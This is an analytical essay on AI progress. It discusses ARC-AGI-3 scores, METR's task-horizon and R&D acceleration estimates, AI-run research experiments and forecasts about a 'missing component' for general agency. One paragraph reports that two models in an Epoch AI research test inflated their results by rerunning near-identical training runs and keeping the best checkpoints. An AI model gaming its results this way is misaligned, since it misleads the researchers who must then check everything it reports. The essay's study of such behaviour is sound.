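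Human performance is a less exact standard for comparison than the phrase "humans can solve 100%" suggests. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* explains that about nine or ten people tried each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, and the organisers kept the puzzles that at least two people solved within two attempts. One person working alone would miss some of them. On the original ARC test, a separate study found that online workers solved an average of 64% of the public evaluation puzzles.

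Small models could also score well. A network with 76 million parameters, about a twentieth the size of GPT-2, was trained from scratch and reached 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard. That is higher than the previous year's winning score on the private leaderboard. Good training for a narrow kind of problem can evidently replace much general knowledge.

ARC-AGI-3, an interactive benchmark launched in March 2026, tests an agent on small video games it has never seen. At each turn, the agent receives a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal, and it scores no points along the way. It might press a key, see a coloured block move, guess that the block is the piece it controls, and test whether touching another shape opens a door. To earn full marks, it has to complete every level in no more actions than a comparison group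 of people who were also new to the game. Random trial and error therefore scores badly even when it eventually works.

At first, models did very badly on ARC-AGI-3. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, give the best verified scores as 0.51% in March and 7.78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the July score "scandalous" for a model otherwise so capable.

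Much of the problem was memory. OpenAI tripled the model's score by enabling two settings (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). One let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other compressed long histories to fit in the context window. With both enabled, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

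ARC Prize now reports scores with two kinds of software around the model. The standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes from one move to the next. A provider adapter also keeps the model's internal record of its reasoning.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
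| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. On games that developers had not seen, it worked out the rules, wrote them down in its own shorthand and used them to plan. An agent that lost track of pieces or kept repeating a losing plan could not do this, so the skills needed for Sotala's sliding puzzle and noughts-and-crosses examples have clearly improved. The ARC results have much less bearing on his jacket example, which came from open-ended writing.

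The same weights went from poor scores to nearly perfect ones when the software stopped discarding the model's reasoning, which counts against the stronger forms of the missing-component view. Developers added this memory with a setting, though a supporter could still say that it was the missing component. Marcus could claim some credit, because the models did well by writing down explicit rules. Zeng and colleagues went further and had models write each game's rules as a program, test it against what had happened and use it to plan. Their best system scored about 99% on the public games with unchanged weights, although it used a second model to replay games on which it had scored below 80 and kept the better result.

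A result from the open competition supports the same conclusion. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that scored 75.56 on the ARC-AGI-3 public leaderboard using one GPU for nine hours. The agent kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs, and its weights were not trained on the test games. Frieder credits the result to many small design and training choices rather than a single decisive component.

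A 64-by-64 grid is still a very simple world. The games require only basic ideas such as objects and counting, and nothing changes until the agent moves. They also don't require the slow improvement through practice that Sutton and Byrnes have in mind, since a player who has worked out the rules is nearly finished. GPT-5.6 has beaten Pokémon FireRed, which takes much longer, but there are many guides to that game on the web. Patel's proposed test, mastering a video game that the AI has never seen, would reveal more about learning over time if the game were long enough.

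### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

A model that can solve a hard problem once may still be unreliable on easy ones. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google collected 544 questions that people find easy, based on questions that some model had got wrong. The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the researchers required a model to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly altered versions, the average for those five fell to 86%.

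If the models had failed on the same few questions every time, the stricter score would have stayed near 97%. The drop means that, although they failed on only about 3% of the questions in any one try, they failed at least once on about 14%, and could answer most of that 14% correctly, but not every time. Reinforcement learning is good at correcting this kind of inconsistency because it makes successful answers more probable.

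Vision may be a deeper problem. It accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with images than with text. If a model misreads a picture, more reasoning can't recover the detail it missed. This fits LeCun's doubts about learning mainly from text, but better training on images could also fix the problem.

### How long a task can be

The evaluator METR measures how long a task can be before a model is as likely to fail as to succeed. Its researchers record how long skilled people take on a range of software tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve such as

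P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time a person needs, b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon. At t = h, the chance of success is 50%. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

In February 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. That interval spans four doublings, or more than two years of progress at the earlier pace. The estimate was uncertain because the model could do nearly all of METR's tasks, and few were long enough to show where it would start to fail. Several stronger models have come out since and would be even harder to measure with the same tasks.

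A 14.5-hour horizon means that a model has a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a person 14.5 hours, not that it can reliably work alone for that long. If b is 1, the same model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of 3.6 hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes. Its chance of completing a project that would take a person a month (170 hours) is 8%. An employer who can check the result and try again may find a 50% chance useful. For an agent that runs a warehouse, where mistakes cost money, the nine-minute figure may be more relevant.

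A task's length is a smaller obstacle when something catches mistakes along the way. The Riemann proof is 17 million lines long, and an error in any essential line would have made it invalid. Lean could detect such errors as the work progressed, so Claude could correct them. Most jobs that last for months have no such checker.

Even in programming, a change can pass all the usual tests and still duplicate existing code or make the program harder for the next programmer to work on. FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades changes on whether the project's maintainers would accept them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. By then, models had solved most of SWE-bench Verified, which relies on automated tests. Part of the difference may be that FrontierCode's tasks are harder, but it also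 suggests that models pass tests more easily than they produce work an experienced colleague would approve.

Results on tasks other than software are harder to interpret. In December 2026 the technology site Paktechstan reported that AI agents had run 15 real businesses for 77 hours and lost money on every one. Many people would also lose money in their first three days of running a business, so the result means little without a comparison to humans.

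### Missing ability or uneven progress?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones, though they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, November 2026). The Riemann proof illustrates the gap. A computer could check the proof, but Alpöge also tried to produce a version for people to read, which only a reader could judge. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that this version came to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

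One explanation for the gap is that models lack a general ability to judge for themselves what is worth doing and whether they have done it well. Training on checkable tasks would hide this weakness because the checker supplies the judgement. Sotala's and Sutskever's views fit this explanation. Williams raises a similar possibility, that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The other explanation is that developers have trained models more on tasks that are easy to check, and that models will improve at open-ended work as developers find better ways to reward it. Supporters of the scaling view would expect this.

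Results on ARC-AGI-3 somewhat support the second reading, since models went from scoring almost nothing to above the human standard within six months on games they had not seen. But the games have a definite score, and developers can easily generate similar ones for practice, so they belong on the checkable side of the gap. Models also naturally fail a new test when it first appears, because its designers choose problems that current models can't solve. So neither a low score at launch nor a quick rise afterwards proves whether models can cope with novelty.

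A growing gap is compatible with both readings too. Suppose the time horizon is 16 hours for checkable tasks and 2 hours for open-ended ones, and both double every six months. A year later they are 64 and 8 hours. The gap has grown from 14 hours to 56, but open-ended work is still 18 months behind. Telling the two readings apart requires measuring whether that delay stays the same, shrinks or grows.

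To measure the delay, researchers would need open-ended tasks chosen without looking at what models get wrong. They could draw real assignments at random from many occupations, keep them secret, and test each new generation of models on them. Experienced people would grade the results without knowing who did the work. If the delay stayed constant or shrank, even in occupations for which no developer had built practice tasks, that would favour uneven progress as the explanation. If scores rose only in occupations that developers had trained for, while models kept getting better at mathematics and programming, a missing ability would be the better explanation.

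ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. A more direct test of Ord's claim in mathematics would have models and mathematicians each propose questions in the same field. Other mathematicians would then choose which ones to work on without knowing who proposed them. If the models' questions led to as many useful results over the next few years as the mathematicians' questions, it would be hard to argue that models can only answer questions. If mathematicians kept abandoning the models' questions while models still proved everything people asked them to, Ord would have strong evidence that asking is a separate ability.

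## How long a missing part would hold AI back

If mathematicians did find that asking good questions is a separate ability, developers would have to discover what provides it, recognise that it works and build it into a large model. A missing part implies that general agency is decades away only if the part is also slow to find, though people who think language models lack something often draw that conclusion.

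### Estimating the wait from past breakthroughs

In May 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, used the dates of earlier breakthroughs to estimate the wait for a new one. He applied Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. Transformers were nine years old, so the rule predicts about nine more years before something equally revolutionary replaces them. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives sixteen more years for a breakthrough of that size.

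The rule assumes that the present is equally likely to fall at any point in an era. Suppose an era has lasted t years so far. It will end within a further a years only if at least t/(t + a) of its full length has already passed. The chance of being that far along is 1 − t/(t + a), so

P(the era ends within a years) = a/(t + a).

With t = 9, the chance of a successor to the transformer within three years is 3/12, or 25%. With t = 16, the chance of a successor to deep learning reaches 25% after five years and four months, which Alexander rounds to five years. He notes that people who expect language models to reach AGI on their own think it will take about as long. But the formula also gives a 25% chance that nothing replaces the transformer for another 27 years.

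The result depends mostly on how large a breakthrough is missing. The table applies the formula to other dates on Alexander's list of landmarks.

| Last breakthrough of the size required | Years since then | 25% chance of another within | 50% chance of another within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) | 4 | 16 months | 4 years |
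| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years 4 months | 16 years |
| Multi-layer networks (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years |

Moving a start date by a year or two changes the estimate little. If deep learning began with AlexNet in 2012, the 25% point comes after four years and eight months instead. But for a sceptic who thinks AI took a wrong turn in the 1960s, the same formula gives a wait of decades.

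The list is too short to test the rule properly. In 1976, nine years after multi-layer networks, the formula would have given a 25% chance of the next landmark within three years. The landmark took another 34 years, but the formula gives a wait that long a 21% chance, so one such miss doesn't refute it. Alexander also chose the landmarks with hindsight. Few people in 2017 knew how important the transformer would become, and its successor could already exist unrecognised.

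A successor also might not lead to general agency. None of the landmarks on the list, including the transformer, has done so yet. If the next breakthrough of that size has an even chance of supplying the missing part, the chance of getting that part within three years falls from 25% to 12.5%.

Alexander thinks the wait will be shorter than his rule predicts. New ideas may get harder to find, but fields usually add enough researchers to keep the time between advances roughly constant, and AI has added them unusually fast. Suppose research effort doubles every three years and ideas don't get harder to find. The nine years since the transformer then contain 7 units of effort (1 + 2 + 4), and the next three contain 8. Applying his rule to effort instead of years gives an 8/15, or 53%, chance of a successor within three years.

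He also expects developers to put a new idea to use quickly. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the chips. This argument is most convincing for a design that runs well on GPUs. If researchers overlooked the missing part because GPUs run it badly, developers might need new chips too. The first version could also be too weak to use. In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, one reader imagined an agent that learns on the job but needs 500 to 1,000 demonstrations of a task that a person picks up in 5 to 10. Few employers would have the patience to train it.

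Alexander's last argument is that leading developers won't risk a new approach while scaling still works. If scaling stalls, he expects a few months of confusion while they try existing proposals, and then more progress. His estimate of a few months is the least supported number in his argument. LeCun published his proposal in 2022, and nobody has yet turned it into anything as broadly useful as a language model. But if developers have mostly ignored alternatives, they have done little serious searching in the nine years since the transformer, and a determined search could go faster than the rule implies. AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence have raised the money to begin such a search.

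### Whether AI could do the searching

In November 2026 Patel gave a different reason to expect a short wait. He accepts that GPT-6 can't do his video editor's job, but argues that current models don't need the missing ability if they can do the research that finds it. He thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. After that, he expects a single year to bring as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

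Patel's argument relies on AI research having checkable results. He notes that deep learning has advanced for a decade and a half without much new theory. He thinks many discoveries come from connecting known ideas and persistently trying things, which models do well. His example is the transformer. Researchers had already found attention useful before 2017, and his friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented the full design two years earlier.

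That claim suggests an experiment. Researchers could train a model only on text from before 2017, give it the recurrent translation networks of the time and plenty of computation, and see whether it came up with anything like the transformer. If it did, current methods could find at least one component as important as the one sceptics think is missing.

Cindy Wu, a critic Patel answered in his reply to objections, argued that before a system can improve a measure, someone has to define it in a way the system can't game, and that Patel had skipped this hard part. She thought turning fuzzy concepts into such measures was most of the work of making AGI.

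Patel replied that good measures already exist, including the loss on text held back from training, how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, and how many open mathematical problems it solves. He added that a good learning algorithm usually helps in many areas. Google researchers designed the transformer for translation, but it also turned out to be good at generating images. Developers first refined reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming. If he is right, agents could find a better algorithm using a few narrow measures and still get a generally better model.

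The ARC-AGI-3 games are a useful check on this answer because they are very close to one of Patel's measures. Models now play them almost perfectly but still can't replace his video editor. Agents trying to raise the score on these games would have reached a nearly perfect score without finding what the editor has that models lack. Pretraining loss has a similar weakness, because models with nearly the same loss can differ a lot in ability.

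A test closer to the missing ability would check whether an agent runs a business better in its sixth month than in its first, but each trial of a new algorithm would take six months. Wu's objection is therefore strongest for the abilities that models seem to lack, while Patel's reply works well for abilities that can be tested quickly.

### How much AI speeds up research now

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

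METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), is Anthropic's capabilities index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

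METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. Its rough guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If so, progress would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI, instead of 1.9 times. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR considered most informative. The public data are also ambiguous. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that data on released models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The acceleration is clearer when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models. The result still surprised well-informed people such as Greenblatt, who had debated Byrnes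 about brain-like AI and expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the overall pace would require a much larger speed-up in the researchers' own work. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Suppose better software normally provides a share s of progress and extra computation provides the rest. If computation keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve 1 + 1/s times as fast to double the overall pace, or 3 times as fast when s is a half and 2.5 times when s is two-thirds.

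If labour and computation for experiments matter equally, the speed of software progress grows only as the square root of labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra takes a range of 2 to 3 for the speedup in software progress, which requires AI to multiply researchers' labour by 4 to 9. She raises this to about 10, or ten days' work per researcher per day, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

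OpenAI's figures make a tenfold speed-up of labour look high, at least for agents working alone. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks people gave them in October, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the heaviest users spent up to $23,000 a day on agents.

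If a researcher's job consisted entirely of such tasks and failed attempts took no time, a 46% success rate would make the researcher 1.9 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require agents to take over 90% of the work. A success rate for unaided work leaves out the benefits of people correcting an agent halfway through or running experiments they would never have had time for. But researchers choose which tasks to hand over, probably favouring those that agents do well, so agents might do worse on the rest of the job.

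### Research from start to finish

Someone looking for a missing part has to come up with an idea, turn it into an experiment, interpret the results and decide what to try next, which involves more than a series of four-hour tasks. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test of this whole process. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours, blocked internet access, and asked them for a new training method that would beat a strong existing one.

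The standard for comparison was the self-distillation technique, a human method the models had not seen, in which a model learns by rereading its own failed attempts. It suits this question because supporters of the weak-training view want methods that learn more from each attempt. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training. At equal training time it achieved 15%, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5 achieved 2%, according to Owen's full report (2026), which is no useful improvement.

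Both models inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best scores. Fable 5 described some of these repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The best of ten runs of a useless method will, on average, score about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true level. This is the kind of gaming Wu had in mind, and it happened on a measure researchers had defined in advance. People then had to check everything the models reported.

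The human paper was probably in the newer models' training data. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding the method from memory, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but stopped after several bad results. Neither fully matched the original, so implementing a known idea was still difficult. But the test covers only one invention, and most human attempts to invent a training method fail too. A fairer comparison would give several human teams the same 3,000 GPU-hours and count how many matched the published result.

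*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on two research questions that had no fixed score to improve. The questions came from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering and wrote a paper on each question, but the researchers behind the original submissions reviewed both papers and rejected them. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and people may judge a rival answer to their own question harshly. Still, the agents completed the engineering, which suggests that their remaining weakness lay elsewhere.

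Agents can also choose their own research questions, but so far the questions have not been very good. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), an agent with a set of written instructions produced five papers without any research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers roughly good enough for a workshop but not for a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty and generality. Nobody had checked these reviewers against human decisions, so their approval is weak evidence of the papers' quality. The low marks for novelty fit Ord's doubts about AI's ability to ask powerful questions.

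These failures are compatible with METR's finding. Researchers can work much faster when agents write code and monitor experiments, even if no agent can finish a good project alone. The evidence that AI can greatly help researchers search for a missing part is much stronger than the evidence that it can find one itself. That could change soon. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, although people still set its priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

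### Why the search could stay slow

In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), Nathan Lambert predicts that models will be superhuman at programming large groups of GPUs within a few years. He expects this to make it far easier for researchers to try ideas, but not to make models "dramatically different in nature". He finds it reasonable to expect AI to automate pretraining research in two to three years, but only research on architecture and data for the current class of models.

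Lambert and Patel agree on a good deal. If experiments become cheap, good ideas become the scarce resource, as Lambert says himself. A person with an unusual idea could then test it in a week instead of a year. Lambert's view implies a long wait for a missing part only if people, as well as models, have few good ideas, or if testing those ideas properly remains expensive.

Testing could well continue to require a lot of compute, because some ideas, like the transformer, show most of their advantage only at large scale. If a fair trial needs 10²³ operations, the 10²⁶ that a leading model might use would be enough for 1,000 trials, and greater programming skill would not increase that number. Agents could choose the trials more wisely, but that requires research judgement they currently lack.

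John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, told Patel about a similar limit. Each new model catches up with people in some areas, and then the areas where its judgement is still poor hold the work back. A model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make a researcher 100 times as productive. Schulman thinks this cycle could repeat more often than people expect.

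In September, the technology writer Ramez Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. For example, if a 10% improvement in AI speeds up research enough to bring a further 2% improvement, which brings another 0.4%, and so on, the total levels off at 12.5%. The loop sustains itself only if each round brings at least as much improvement as the one before.

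Naam also argued that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's later estimate weakens that claim, although a doubling falls short of runaway acceleration. His main argument matters less for how soon a missing part would be found than for whether an intelligence explosion would happen. AI can shorten the search just by making researchers faster for a few years, even if the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself.

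### Forecasts that depend on the answer

In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gives a 10% to 20% chance that, within three years, AI will improve AI so efficiently that research advances very quickly with a roughly fixed supply of chips and data. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the chance above 50%. He doesn't deny that current systems have serious weaknesses, such as learning too little from their data, but he thinks AI will more likely than not fully automate AI research in 2027, and that those weaknesses will then disappear relatively quickly.

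Erdil's median date for full automation of work is 2040, yet he expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online game store, by the end of 2027. He evidently thinks a system could do this and still be many years from general competence. If both forecasts are right, success at games would be a poor guide to whether researchers had found the missing part, unless they also measured how quickly the AI learned each game.

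Hassabis gives even odds that one or two big ideas are still missing. Combining his estimate with Alexander's rule shows how much the speed of the search matters. In the table below, research at twice the old pace fits six years of work into three. The last column adds Hassabis's 50% chance that nothing big is missing to the chance that developers find one missing idea the size of the transformer.

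| Pace of the search | Successor to the transformer within 3 years | Successor to deep learning within 3 years | All the big ideas known within 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 25% | 16% | 63% |
| 1.4 times as fast | 32% | 21% | 66% |
| Twice as fast | 40% | 27% | 70% |
| Ten times as fast | 77% | 65% | 88% |

The calculation assumes that AI speeds up the search for new designs as much as it speeds up progress on benchmarks, which nobody has shown. It also assumes that the first successor is the right one. If the chance of that is only 50%, the 70% figure for a doubled pace falls to 60%. Changing the speed of the search moves the total by only a few points, except at the tenfold pace. Most of the total comes from Hassabis's guess that there may be no big idea left to find.
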